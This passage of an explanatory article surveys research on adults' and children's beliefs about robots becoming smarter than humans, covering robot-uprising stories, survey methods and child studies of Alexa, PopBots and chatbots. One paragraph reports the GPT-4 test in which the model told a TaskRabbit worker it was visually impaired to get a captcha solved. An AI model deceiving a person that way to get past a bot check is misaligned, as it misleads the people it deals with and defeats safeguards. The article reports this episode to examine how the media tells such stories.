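# Public and Children's Beliefs about Robots Becoming Smarter than Humans, and the Stories behind Them

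## Stories about intelligent machines and how beliefs about them are measured

Public beliefs about intelligent machines are the views of people outside the field of artificial intelligence (AI) on how clever machines are or will become, whether humans will keep control of them, and what work machines should do. Psychologists, education researchers and polling firms have asked preschoolers, schoolchildren, museum visitors and national samples of adults about these beliefs.

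Public beliefs about AI matter to governments. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords complained that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), a survey of the British public, notes that if the committee was right, people who expect too much of AI may trust systems that harm them, while people who fear it too much may refuse a useful diagnostic tool or press for rules that stifle good work. A survey alone cannot settle whether the committee was right. It can record that someone expects machines to outthink humans, but finding out where that person got the idea and whether it is true takes other kinds of evidence.

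A common explanation for beliefs about robots becoming smarter than humans is that they come from AI narratives, which are recurring stories about intelligent machines in fiction, news or politics. The most familiar is the robot uprising.

### Smarter, in control, or in service

People who talk about robots "taking over" often combine three beliefs: that machines are, or will be, more intelligent than humans (machine superiority); that machines will gain control over humans or the world against human wishes (takeover); and that robots exist to work for people and obey them (servitude). A person can hold any one of these without the other two.

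In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked 397 adults to compare machines with humans at thirteen tasks. On average, the participants thought machines were better at predicting the weather and identifying faces, which a person can believe without worrying about it. They thought humans were much better at diagnosing mental illness and judging job interviews. So "smarter" can mean smarter at one job, which is a far weaker claim than superhuman AI, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks.

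Machines would not need to be highly intelligent to take over, because weapons and a serious software fault would be enough. Someone who thinks drones are stupid can still fear that a swarm of armed ones will one day hold a city against its inhabitants.

A person can believe that machines are for serving people, and want a robot to vacuum the stairs, without thinking the robot clever or dangerous. Something close to this view seems to be common in Britain. In the *Scary Robots* survey, 48% thought AI was likely to make daily life easier by taking on more tasks, and 30% thought computers were likely to become more powerful than us. At least 18% therefore expected the help without rating the loss of power as likely.

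### A short history of the robot story

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which grew out of four workshops with more than 150 specialists, traces the oldest known story of something like AI to Homer's *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE. In the poem, Hephaestus, the lame god of metalworking, has golden servants with intelligence, voices and strength who help him work. In other legends, he also made Talos, a bronze giant that patrolled the shores of Crete and threw rocks at invaders.

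Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, read these classical machines as mostly straightforward wishes, for a servant who always obeys or a soldier who never tires. Adrienne Mayor, a historian of ancient science at Stanford, takes a darker view in the World Economic Forum's *This is what the ancient Greeks had to say about robotics* (2019), observing that none of the myths ends well once the artificial beings reach Earth. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the golden attendants never leave the god's workshop and so fall outside Mayor's observation.

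Darker versions became more common in Europe from the Middle Ages on. The thirteenth-century scholar Roger Bacon was rumoured to have a bronze head that could answer any question, and in such tales somebody usually destroys the head. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is made of flesh, but the novel set the pattern for the following century of robot stories, in which a man makes a being that turns on him.

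The word "robot" dates from 1920, when the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote the play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*). His brother Josef suggested the name, from *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are manufactured workers who rebel and destroy the people who made them. Kanta Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* compares *R.U.R.* and the film *Blade Runner* with the long history of slave revolts, and suggests that if human slaves were right to rebel, a machine with a mind might be right to do so too. In such stories, servitude causes the takeover, which may be one reason people so easily treat the two as a single idea.

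The American writer Isaac Asimov coined the disparaging term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that creations will rise up against their makers. His fictional robots obey built-in laws that forbid them to harm people. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls these laws a storytelling device and points out that there would be no story if they worked perfectly. Readers have sometimes taken them for an engineering proposal.

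In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware, sees humans as a threat, starts a nuclear war and builds killer robots to hunt the survivors. The Royal Society found that many British news outlets used a picture of the Terminator when they covered AI safety. Its explanation is that journalists in a hurry use stock images, and that stories about conflict hold an audience better than stories about a perfect world.

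Stories have also long included gentler machines. Japan's Astro Boy, a friendly robot child, first appeared in a 1952 manga. Pixar's WALL-E (2008) is a small rubbish-compacting robot who tidies an abandoned Earth, and Baymax, from Disney's *Big Hero 6* (2014), is an inflatable robot nurse. Young children have probably come across Baymax before Skynet. But *WALL-E* also shows machines as a threat. The passengers of its spaceship have grown so used to being waited on that they hardly walk, and the autopilot refuses to give up the controls.

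News reports can follow the same plots. In an early test of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, the model got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by pretending to be visually impaired. Commentators retold this as a machine's cunning scheme, leaving out the researchers' role. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the researchers had told the model to use TaskRabbit, given it an account and a false identity, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. The popular version is partly true, since the model did invent the excuse, but the plan came from humans.

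### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal identified four hopes, each paired with a fear, in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. Baker (2024) reports in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* that Cave and Dihal chose the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction that was still in print or considered a classic, and non-fiction such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

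| Hope | Fear | How the hope turns into the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity | Repairs and replacements go so far that the person becomes more machine than human |
| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: people become redundant | The machine takes over the work that gave people a living or a purpose |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | The artificial friend is so agreeable that human company seems a poor substitute |
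| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its owners | The weapon stops obeying |

Cave and Dihal argue that each hope is paired with a disaster because the conditions for fulfilling the hope also make the disaster possible, and that control determines which of the two happens. In their account, people want a machine that can do everything they can do and more, so it needs intellect and the ability to act on its own. But a machine that can act on its own can also act against its owner's wishes. They write that humans want beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", two requirements that are in tension. Dihal also said in a Cambridge lecture that the qualities that would let machines fulfil our hopes would leave them free to choose not to. Asimov made a similar point in 1981, in a passage that Aberystwyth University reproduces online: "As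 the human control decreases, the machine becomes frightening in exact proportion".

The emphasis on control has some independent support. The Royal Society's report mentions an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI.

The argument is strongest for the all-purpose servant and weaker for ordinary tools. A dishwasher makes life easier but cannot refuse to work, and a program can predict rain better than every human forecaster without wanting anything. "Control" also covers different events here. In an uprising, the machines seize power, which is takeover in the strict sense. In alienation, people gradually drift away from each other by their own choices. A collection built largely from box-office hits and English-language classics shows which stories sold. Researchers have to ask people to find out how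 many believe them.

### Ways of asking

Open questions let respondents answer in their own words. Cave and colleagues, for example, asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and 622 replied. Such answers show what comes to mind first, which a list of options cannot. But they are a poor measure of how many people hold a belief, because someone who doesn't mention an uprising may still expect one.

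Young children cannot fill in a questionnaire, so researchers talk to them or ask them to draw. An interviewer can follow up a puzzling answer, and a drawing may show details the child would not put into words. Both methods depend heavily on an adult's interpretation. A boy who draws a robot with laser eyes may expect to meet one, or may just like drawing lasers. Interviews are also slow, so samples tend to be small.

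A forced-choice question makes the respondent pick one of several competing statements, such as "Robots will one day be smarter than people" or "Robots will never be smarter than people." People with no opinion or a mixed one must still choose, and the results don't distinguish their answers from those of people with firm beliefs.

An agree-or-disagree item shows respondents only one statement, which risks acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement one is shown. If 60% agree that robots will take over, some of them might also have agreed that robots never will. Pollsters can check for this by showing half of the sample the opposite statement. Rating scales avoid a bare yes or no, but researchers must decide how to group the scores. Cave and colleagues used a ten-point scale and counted scores of 8 to 10 as "likely" and 1 to 3 as "unlikely", so an answer of 7 counted as neither.

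A statement that combines two beliefs is ambiguous in any format. The British survey's statement for the uprising story was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". A respondent who called this likely could have been thinking of a revolt or only of very capable computers.

Experiments are the best way to find out what causes people's answers. Researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of a question or text, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the version they saw. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, recruited 403 people online and showed them 16 possible worries about AI. It gave 200 of them a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the other 203 both the definition and a fuller description.

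Langer and colleagues paid volunteers from the website Prolific, of whom 78% were from the United Kingdom and 65% were women. These volunteers are a convenience sample, which means that they were easy to reach and their answers may not represent any wider population. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, so such a study can show that a word changes people's answers, but not what share of Britons would give a certain answer.

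Many studies are correlational: they don't assign participants to different conditions, so they can show that two things go together but not that one causes the other. Langer and colleagues found, for example, that participants who enjoyed technology were less inclined to anthropomorphise machines, meaning to attribute human traits such as feelings or intentions to them. They warned that this was only a correlation, because they had randomised the wording but not participants' enjoyment of technology. Comparisons between science-fiction fans and other people have the same problem, because people who already find robots frightening may be more drawn to science fiction.

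### What people picture when they hear "robot" or "AI"

One early measure of public fear combined fear of robots with fear of artificial intelligence. Liang and Lee took four items from an American survey of fears: robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, "artificial intelligence", and people trusting AI to do work. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) criticises this and calls for a clear distinction between the terms. A high score might reflect a fear of machines rebelling or of losing a job to one.

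Dictionaries define a robot as either an artificial being, typically made of metal, that looks something like a person or an animal, or a machine that carries out complicated movements. Both kinds have a body, but AI doesn't need one. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI, 25% of the answers mentioned robots. The researchers worry that picturing AI as robots draws attention to killers with guns and away from less visually striking problems, such as biased software.

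Langer and colleagues tested the effect of the words themselves. Each of their 397 participants saw one of ten terms, among them "robot", "artificial intelligence", "computer" and "algorithm", and rated whatever the term brought to mind. Participants found robots more tangible than AI and easier for humans to control, although stories have depicted robot revolts for a century. They attributed more human characteristics to AI than to most of the others. In a second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work, such as the evaluation of an employee. Those who read that a "robot" had made the decision trusted it more than those who read that "artificial intelligence" had.

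But the choice of term made no significant difference when participants judged whether the machine would do better than a human at the thirteen tasks. Langer and colleagues suspect that the explicit comparison with a person led participants to take every term to mean "not a human". If so, the choice of term may affect answers about superiority less than answers about control or trust, though the tasks were specific jobs and not intelligence in general.

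Even the word "AI" covers machines that people regard very differently. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, found that participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, but held a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. The verbs writers use to describe AI may also affect how people regard it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) sorts humanlike wording about AI into categories such as sensing, feeling, talking and thinking, and questions participants before and after the study. Researchers tend to ask children about robots, while national pollsters tend to ask adults about AI, so the choice of word, as well as age, may partly explain differences between their answers.

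## Young children asked whether a machine is smarter than they are

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab use a "monster game" to question children who are too young for an ordinary survey. Two monsters disagree about a machine. For example, one believes the machine is smarter than the child, and the other believes the child is smarter. The child sides with one monster or stays in the middle. This is a forced-choice question that lets the child opt out. Because each belief has its own monster, a child who likes to agree still has to choose which monster to agree with.

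### The monster game with Alexa, Google Home and a toy robot

Druga, Breazeal and colleagues (2017), in *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?*, played the game with 26 children aged 3 to 10. The study used four machines: Alexa and Google Home, which are voice assistants inside loudspeakers; Cozmo, a toy robot with wheels, a lifting arm and expressive eyes; and Julie, a chatbot on a tablet. Each group spent 15 minutes with one machine, answered ten questions by placing stickers nearer to one monster or the other, and then moved on to a second machine. The title comes from a six-year-old girl who asked several of the devices that question.

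| Age | Answer | Alexa | Google Home | Cozmo | Julie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | It is smarter than me | 20% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 3–4 | In the middle | 20% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 3–4 | It is not as smart as me | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 6–10 | It is smarter than me | 100% | 43% | 20% | no data |
| 6–10 | In the middle | 0% | 57% | 40% | no data |
| 6–10 | It is not as smart as me | 0% | 0% | 40% | no data |

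Every older child who judged Alexa called it smarter than themselves, while 43% said so of Google Home and 20% of Cozmo. The study had only 12 children in the younger group and 14 in the older one, no group judged all four machines, and four children lost focus and dropped out. Druga and colleagues give no counts, but 43% would match three children out of seven, and 20% would match one out of five. Almost all the younger group's percentages are also consistent with five children per machine, in which case one child changing their answer would move a result by 20 percentage points. The older children's gap between Alexa and Cozmo is wide enough to be interesting, but the results can't be used to estimate what share of American children think Alexa is smarter than they are.

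The interviews are more useful because they show how children decided. Violet, aged seven, knew a lot about sloths and quizzed the devices on them. She said Alexa "knows nothing about sloths", but Google Home had answered, so it was "a little bit smarter". Her ranking is the reverse of the one in the table, and it might have been different if she had asked about another animal.

Mia, aged nine and a half, used the same method and decided that Google Home "probably already is as smart as me", because they had gone back and forth about things Mia already knew. The method can't support a much stronger conclusion, since questions a child can already answer may show that a machine knows less than the child or keeps up, but not that it knows more. A child who says the machine is smarter has to trust answers the child can't check, or judge by something else, such as speed.

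Children still test machines this way. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) reports that children and adolescents deliberately ask newer chatbots questions they already know the answers to, and that children adjust their next question based on how accurate the last reply seemed.

### PopBots: before and after a few lessons

Two years later, the Media Lab group asked more children, this time twice. In *A is for Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Park and Breazeal (2019) taught 80 children aged 4 to 6, from four Boston-area schools, with a set of robots and activities called PopBots. The children built a LEGO robot around a smartphone and trained it in three activities of 10 to 15 minutes each. In the first, they entered the rules of rock-paper-scissors and played against the robot, which used their earlier moves to predict the next one. In the second, they sorted some foods into healthy and unhealthy,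 and the robot sorted the rest by their similarity to those examples. In the third, the robot reworked a child's tune to make it sound happy or sad.

Before the lessons, 62% of the children were unsure whether robots were smarter than they were. They had firmer views on other points, with 66% thinking that robots could learn and only 3% rejecting the statement that robots always follow rules. After the lessons, fewer children were unsure, and the age groups' answers diverged. More than half of the pre-kindergarten children (aged 4 or 5) now said that robots were smarter than they were, compared with 16% of the kindergarteners (aged 5 or 6).

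That is a big difference for about a year of age, and it calls for some caution. The pre-kindergarten children all came from one class of 17 and part of another class of 16. No comparison group answered twice without having lessons, so some children may have made up their minds only because an adult had asked them before. Across the whole sample, the change on this question was not statistically significant, probably because the undecided children split between the two answers. The lessons seem to have made children more willing to answer without pushing them all towards the same answer.

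After the lessons, 80% of the pre-kindergarteners said robots were more like toys than people, compared with 15% of the kindergarteners. If more than half of the pre-kindergarteners also said robots were smarter than they were, at least three in ten gave both answers. Williams and colleagues note that these children saw no contradiction. The answers are compatible because "toy" describes what a thing is for and how people treat it, while "smarter" describes how well it does something, such as guessing the next move in a game. An adult can similarly lose to a pocket chess computer and still treat it as a toy. Some children therefore see robots as both smarter than they are and close to servants before they start school.

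After each activity, the children answered questions about how the robot worked. In one question, a child had taught the robot that ice cream was healthy and bananas were unhealthy, and the children had to say where the robot would put corn. The right answer is "unhealthy", because the robot treats corn as similar to bananas, and 85.5% of the children answered correctly. Among the quarter of children with the lowest overall scores, 58% thought robots were not as smart as themselves, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the top quarter, 73% saw robots as more like people than toys. Williams and colleagues report that these children also tended to see robots as smarter than themselves, but give no percentage.

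The children who best understood that a robot can be taught nonsense were more likely to call it smart. Williams and colleagues suspect that the low scorers did not understand how the robot thinks. But the test questions were about what "the robot thinks", and children had to accept that wording to score well, so the high scorers may partly have picked up the teachers' way of talking. The result also fits poorly with the age difference, since kindergarteners scored slightly higher than the younger children but far fewer of them called robots smarter.

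Some children kept their own idea of a robot throughout. When a researcher asked whether robots were like toys or like people, Robert, aged 5, thought of a robot-shaped climbing frame, and Jane, aged 6, thought of a glass robot in a film. Jane said that the PopBots were just toys and that "the only real robots are in movies." When the researcher objected that there were robots in the lab, Jane said those did not count either, because real robots tell you what to do. Jane had by then programmed a robot but still judged robots by the one in the film, which made the classroom machine seem less impressive.

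### Facts, movement and speech

"Smarter than me" can mean several things to a child, but for many it means knowing a lot. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, surveyed 166 Scottish children aged 8 to 11 in 2022 and interviewed 28 pupils from a slightly wider age range. Of those surveyed, 79% said Alexa was smart, but only 35% thought it always gave correct information. The 11-year-olds were the most likely to call it smart, even though they realised that it made mistakes. In the interviews, the children often explained smartness as quick access to many facts. They tended to place smart speakers above children and below scientists, with exceptions for particular people. One boy said Alexa was "definitely smarter than you. Maybe not me".

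Children do not judge a machine only by whether it knows the answer, though. Bernstein (2006), in *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life*, showed 60 children aged 4 to 7 at Pittsburgh's children's museum pictures of eight things and had them put pennies on whichever ones they thought could think, learn, remember and so on. Nearly all the children (93%) said that a calculator could add numbers, but only 20% said that it could think. For a computer, 27% said that it could think, compared with 60% for a humanoid robot and 58% for a rover, a wheeled robot that looked nothing like a person. Bernstein and the psychologist Kevin Crowley, who was Bernstein's adviser, published an article under almost the same title in 2008.

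Movement may explain the gap. Most children (83%) said each of the two robots could move by itself, and none said this about the computer or the calculator. Movement was also the most common reason children gave for calling a robot alive. Forty-two percent called the humanoid alive, and almost all of them also said it came from a factory. When Bernstein asked children how they knew a robot could think, some said it had a brain, and others said somebody had built it that way or was controlling it. About a third had no answer or mumbled one.

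Bernstein also asked parents about robot toys, books, videos and museum visits. Children with more of these credited the humanoid with about 3.5 of five mental abilities, compared with 2.5 for the others, but did not think it any more biological. They rated the robot about as intelligent as a cat, while the less experienced children rated the cat as more intelligent. Bernstein concludes that children learn from experience to accept a kind of intelligence that isn't alive. This is plausible, but the finding is correlational, and 21 of the 26 experienced children were boys, compared with 10 of the 34 others. The measure also gave points for robot videos and Bionicle figures, so part of the "experience" may have come from stories.

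Seventeen years later, some stationary machines could talk. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba and Nao, a small humanoid robot used in research. The children watched a short video of each and rated how much it could think, have feelings, know good from bad and so on, from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot"). On average, they gave Nao 1.19 for mental abilities, Alexa 1.06 and Roomba 0.66. Alexa, a loudspeaker that never moves, scored close to the humanoid and well above Roomba, which finds its own way round a bedroom. Movement may have impressed the children in Bernstein's study partly because none of the other machines in that study could hold a conversation.

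Reviewing 35 studies of children and chatbots, Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, similarly argue that coherent conversation is enough to make children attribute human traits to a machine, whatever it looks like. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns to produce text from enormous amounts of writing.)

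Flanagan and colleagues did not ask whether the machines were smarter than the child, and their results do not answer that question, because a child can think that Alexa has hardly any mind and still expect it to win a quiz. The older the children were, the less mind they saw in all three machines, and the more likely they were to say that a machine had no choice but to follow its program. In the 2017 monster game, by contrast, all of the older children found Alexa smarter, while not all of the younger ones did. Children may see less of a mind in a voice assistant as they grow up but respect it more as a source of facts, although no study here followed the same children over the years.

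### Do children get it from their parents?

For *How smart are the smart toys?* (2018), Druga, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 children aged 4 to 10 and, separately, 23 of their parents. Everyone watched videos of a mouse and of the robot Cozmo finding their way through a maze, and steered Cozmo through a similar maze by remote control. The mouse and the robot each appeared in three versions, one that searched systematically, one that blundered about, and one that went straight to the cheese by luck.

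About half of the participants, children and parents alike, said that both the mouse and the robot were smarter than they were. Even adults said this about a mouse, probably because the task was hard, since several people got lost while steering. Most participants also rated the robot above the mouse, though the researchers had designed the videos to make the two equal. They rated the lucky mouse highest of the three mice but the lucky robot lowest of the three robots, because they assumed that somebody had given the robot the answers.

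Families differed on whether programming counted in the robot's favor. A nine-year-old chose the mouse because humans had programmed the robot, and the child's mother said separately that the robot wasn't smart because it wasn't alive. An eight-year-old thought the robot had an easier time because humans had programmed it. That child's mother also rated the robot higher, reasoning that the human behind it might be smarter than a mouse. Parent and child picked the same winner in 21 of the 30 pairs.

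Druga and colleagues found that children aged 8 to 10 rated the machines and mice much as their own parents did, while younger children resembled their parents less. They concluded that parents heavily influence such judgments by the age of eight, but the older group had only ten children. The comparison was also loose, because it set each child's closeness to a parent against closeness to all the other participants, including young children. A nine-year-old who reasons more like an adult would resemble a parent on this measure without having learned anything from that parent about robots. Comparing the children with other people's parents would have been a better test. The quotations are more persuasive than the statistics, but they could also reflect either direct teaching or a shared way of talking at home.

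*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) describes an experiment in which children made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both. The paper suggests that children may form more accurate expectations when a parent takes part briefly, with a short talk about what the system can and cannot do.

### Children and generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or pictures on request, gives children much more to judge than Alexa, which mostly looked things up and carried out commands. In *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models*, Kosoy, Jeong and colleagues (2024) met 18 children aged 5 to 12 in museums near San Francisco and typed their requests into ChatGPT and the picture generator DALL-E. Half of the children said that AI could think for itself, and 15 of the 18 chose "friendly" over "scary". An eight-year-old asked ChatGPT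 whether AI was going to take over the world, and other questions from children of that age included "Are you lying?"

In a second study, researchers questioned 15 children before and after they used the programs. The children's average rating for how scary AI was fell from 2.1 to 1.6 on a three-point scale, and the share who thought AI could get upset fell from 60% to 33%. Not all of them answered the second time, so two or three children could account for these drops. The direction is still notable, because one might expect a few minutes of fluent conversation to make the machine seem more human.

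*Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) examined how children think AI reasons. A mental model is the working picture a person uses to explain what a system does and predict what it will do next. At a university open day in Seattle, 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) solved coloured-grid puzzles from ARC, a test researchers use to measure reasoning in AI. Each puzzle requires the solver to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The children then wrote down whether AI could solve such puzzles, and how.

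Their explanations fell into three groups of nearly equal size. Thirty-four children treated intelligence as inherent to AI, like the fifth-grader who wrote that AI could solve the puzzles because "they are really smart". Another 34 thought that AI applied rules or knowledge that people had given it or that it found online. The remaining 38 said that it learned patterns from data. The view that intelligence is inherent to AI became rarer with age and disappeared after grade 6, while learning from data was the most common explanation by grade 7. The youngest and oldest groups were small, with two third-graders and eight eighth-graders. Only three of the 106 children mentioned robots in their explanations.

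In an earlier, smaller session, eight children invented puzzles they thought would be easy for them and hard for AI. A boy in third grade wanted AI to draw a circle out of square pixels. Another child asked how to get out of a box with only a baseball bat. The answer was to miss the ball three times. A girl drew a zombie, a witch, a unicorn and a ghost and asked which was the odd one out. Chatbots in late 2026 can handle all of these. Two children also said that AI can't use Google, which Dangol and colleagues point out was already out of date. These children underestimated AI. Those who expected it to solve the grid puzzles had better reason to, since OpenAI's model o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC in December 2024.

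Children can find a machine trustworthy for reasons other than how smart it is. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built chatbots. The 10-to-13-year-olds set their chatbots to sound more confident than the teenagers set theirs. Some deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do.

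A child who says today that a toy is smarter than they are may also have a stronger case than the PopBots children did. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) describes toys such as Curio and Bondu that run on language models similar to those in chatbots for adults. Such toys still say false things, but they can talk about far more subjects than a preschooler can. The Scottish children's ranking, "above children and below scientists", was generous for the Alexa of 2022, but it would now be too low for the best AI models on many scientific and mathematical problems.

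### The Finnish "misconceptions", five years on

Researchers need a standard for judging whether a child's belief about AI is a misconception, and that standard can go out of date. For *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, Mertala and Fagerlund (2023) collected written answers from 195 pupils in ten classes in the spring of 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The pupils answered five open questions on topics including what AI means, how it works and why people use it. The researchers judged the answers against a 1990 definition by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who described AI as the craft of building machines to do things for which a person would need intelligence.

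They found three kinds of misconception. Ten pupils (5%) did not connect AI with technology at all. Thirty-five (18%) attributed human-like thoughts, feelings or behaviour to it. Twelve (6%) thought that people install its knowledge or intelligence in advance and that it does not learn. Most pupils had none of these misconceptions, though 32 could not say what AI means or how it works. Few had strong views, as only 18% claimed to know the subject well.

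The first kind is still a mistake. One pupil thought AI meant making "quick decisions", and others thought it meant pretending to know things. The Finnish word for AI, *tekoäly*, contributed to this because it joins *äly*, "intelligence", to *teko*, which can mean "artificial" but also "an act". This misunderstanding has little to do with how capable machines are. It is probably rarer now that people use chatbots daily, but a new survey would have to confirm that.

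The belief that AI's knowledge is installed is now partly right. One pupil wrote that "AI is not learnt knowledge", which is false, because language models get their abilities by learning from data. But companies usually finish most of this training before releasing a model, so much of a chatbot's knowledge is in place beforehand, and it adds to this by searching the web or reading what a user gives it. Mertala and Fagerlund also put under this heading the remark that AI is "made intelligence", as opposed to intelligence that arose by itself, though that seems to have been correct even in 2021.

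Most of the disagreement concerns the human-like category, which combines claims that have held up to very different degrees. One pupil wrote that AI means a device with "similar intelligence and knowledge as humans". This was wrong about the phones and speakers of 2021, but it is roughly right about what the leading models can do in late 2026 for a wide range of mental work, and for some of it too modest. Kurzweil's definition requires only that a machine do what takes intelligence in a person. Mertala and Fagerlund take it to imply that AI is not itself intelligent, but it leaves that question open.

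Another pupil wrote that "robots can think". Mertala and Fagerlund dispute such views, arguing that ChatGPT guesses the next word from probabilities and so works differently from a brain. That difference is real, but it does not rule out thinking. Dangol and colleagues describe newer models as breaking a problem into steps, going back over false assumptions and refining an answer before giving it. Someone who calls this thinking is using the word to describe what the system does, and a teacher who marks it as an error is taking a side in a dispute about what thinking is. The teacher would have a stronger case for correcting a child who believes that the machine thinks in the same way as a person.

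One pupil used the word "lifeform", which is still wrong in the biological sense. The claim that AI can have its own emotions goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown that any current system feels anything. Children may get that idea from sources other than films. Mertala and Fagerlund mention that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, may say that virtual assistants have feelings too when asked whether it is a robot. Apple included that answer as a joke, and a child who repeats the claim has believed it.

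One pupil wrote that AI will one day destroy the world. Mertala and Fagerlund read this as a sign of popular culture, and they may well be right about its source. But it is a forecast, and a definition of AI cannot show that a forecast is false. If the pupil did get it from a film, that would be as poor a reason to call it a misconception as to believe it.

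## Children's hopes and fears about robots as servants

Children can think a robot is clever without wanting it to do everything for them. *Don't let the robots walk our dogs* (Rubegni, Malinverni and Yip, 2022) used ten fictional scenarios to study what 60 children aged 8 to 14 thought of social robots, which are built to talk with people and respond to them. The best-known result, which appears in the paper's full title, is that the children would let a robot do their homework but not walk their dogs.

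Rubegni and colleagues grouped the children's views under four themes: agency, comprehension, socioemotional features and physicality. These roughly cover what a robot does on its own, what it understands, how it handles feelings and relationships, and what its body is like. The researchers call the children's mixture of acceptance and rejection "often paradoxical".

The four themes suggest why a child might let a robot do homework but not walk the dog. Homework mostly takes comprehension, while a walk takes a body that can hold a pulling dog, some sense of when the dog is frightened, and a decision about what to do if it bolts. The dog is also a member of the family. The choice still looks backwards in one respect, because a worksheet is useful mainly for what the pupil learns by doing it, whereas a dog gets its exercise whoever holds the lead.

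A child could refuse a robot's help with the dog because the robot might do the job badly, or because the child might not want to lose the time with the dog. A better robot would remove only the first objection. Adults seem to feel something like the second. The dog owners studied by van der Linden, Davidson and colleagues (2022) welcomed technology for cleaning up after their dogs but not for their walks together.

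### Handing over the homework

For *How do you imagine robots?*, Alves-Oliveira, Hastie and colleagues interviewed 41 children aged 11 to 15 in Portugal and Scotland for about ten minutes each. When asked what a robot could do in their home, 44% described a caregiver, 17% a companion and 11% (four or five children) what the researchers labelled a "slave".

The label "slave" is harsher than anything the children are quoted as saying. The example of a slave is a robot that would study, do the homework and do the chores in the child's place. But the example of a caregiver also helps with the housework, and remembers things the child forgets. The slave takes over the work while the caregiver helps with it, a difference that may not matter much to a child who wants the dishes done. The robot's role also depended on the setting. When the same children imagined a robot in a classroom, 40% made it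 a tutor and none made it a slave.

Some children want a robot to fill in for an adult. Popular Science's *Survey Establishes What Kids Want From Robots* describes a survey that asked children in six countries to draw and explain life with a robot. One nine-year-old, whose parents worked a lot and so "can't always help me or play with me or cook something", described a robot that does a parent's work, including playing with the child.

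*If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) reports on three lessons with 37 American fifth-graders in the spring of 2024. The lessons were about generative AI rather than robots, but the jobs the children imagined for it were much the same. In the first lesson, the children wrote and drew what an AI helper could do for them. Some wanted advice or encouragement, some wanted a partner for songwriting or video games, and some wanted the AI to do a whole task for them.

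Some children wanted a servant that would guide them or keep them company while they did the chore themselves. Sophie, who found it hard to clean a bedroom, wanted AI to decide what to keep and where to put it, and said, "I would follow the instructions that it gives me." Noah wanted music and conversation while folding laundry, but would still do the folding. Ava and Ora most clearly wanted to hand work over. Ava wanted the homework done to have time for films and hobbies, and Ora looked forward to being spared half an hour of piano.

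In the second lesson, Ava pointed out that if AI did your homework, "you won't get any practice". Max expected pupils to get good homework marks and then fail their tests. Ora thought teachers would notice the difference between the homework and test marks and might expel the pupil. Finn predicted that pupils would fail their tests, then be unemployed, and finally that "you will die of starvation because you did not graduate".

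Ava's hope and fear concern the same task and are compatible. Ava wanted the evening free and also wanted to be able to do the work, as many adults do. Jude, stuck on 457 ÷ 9, asked for a refresher on long division because being given the answer "would be cheating". That was a way to save some time and still be able to do the work.

The children's fears are hard to weigh, partly because the second lesson's worksheet led them to look for drawbacks by asking when human judgment would be better than AI's support. The fears also differed, with some children afraid of losing a skill and others of getting caught. A child who fears only getting caught will presumably stop doing their own homework once the teacher can't tell.

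These fifth-graders were much warier of machines doing their homework than the title of the 2022 study would suggest. The two studies involved different children and different questions, but the technology had also changed. A robot that did your homework was fiction when Rubegni and colleagues published their scenarios. By the spring of 2024, ChatGPT could do it, about a quarter of the fifth-graders had used a chatbot, and the children talked about the punishment as something that could happen to them.

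In the third lesson, the children chose accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity and friendliness as their own criteria for judging AI helpers. Dangol and colleagues noticed that human control was not prominent among them, even though the children had just been worrying about depending on AI too much.

### Other people's grandparents

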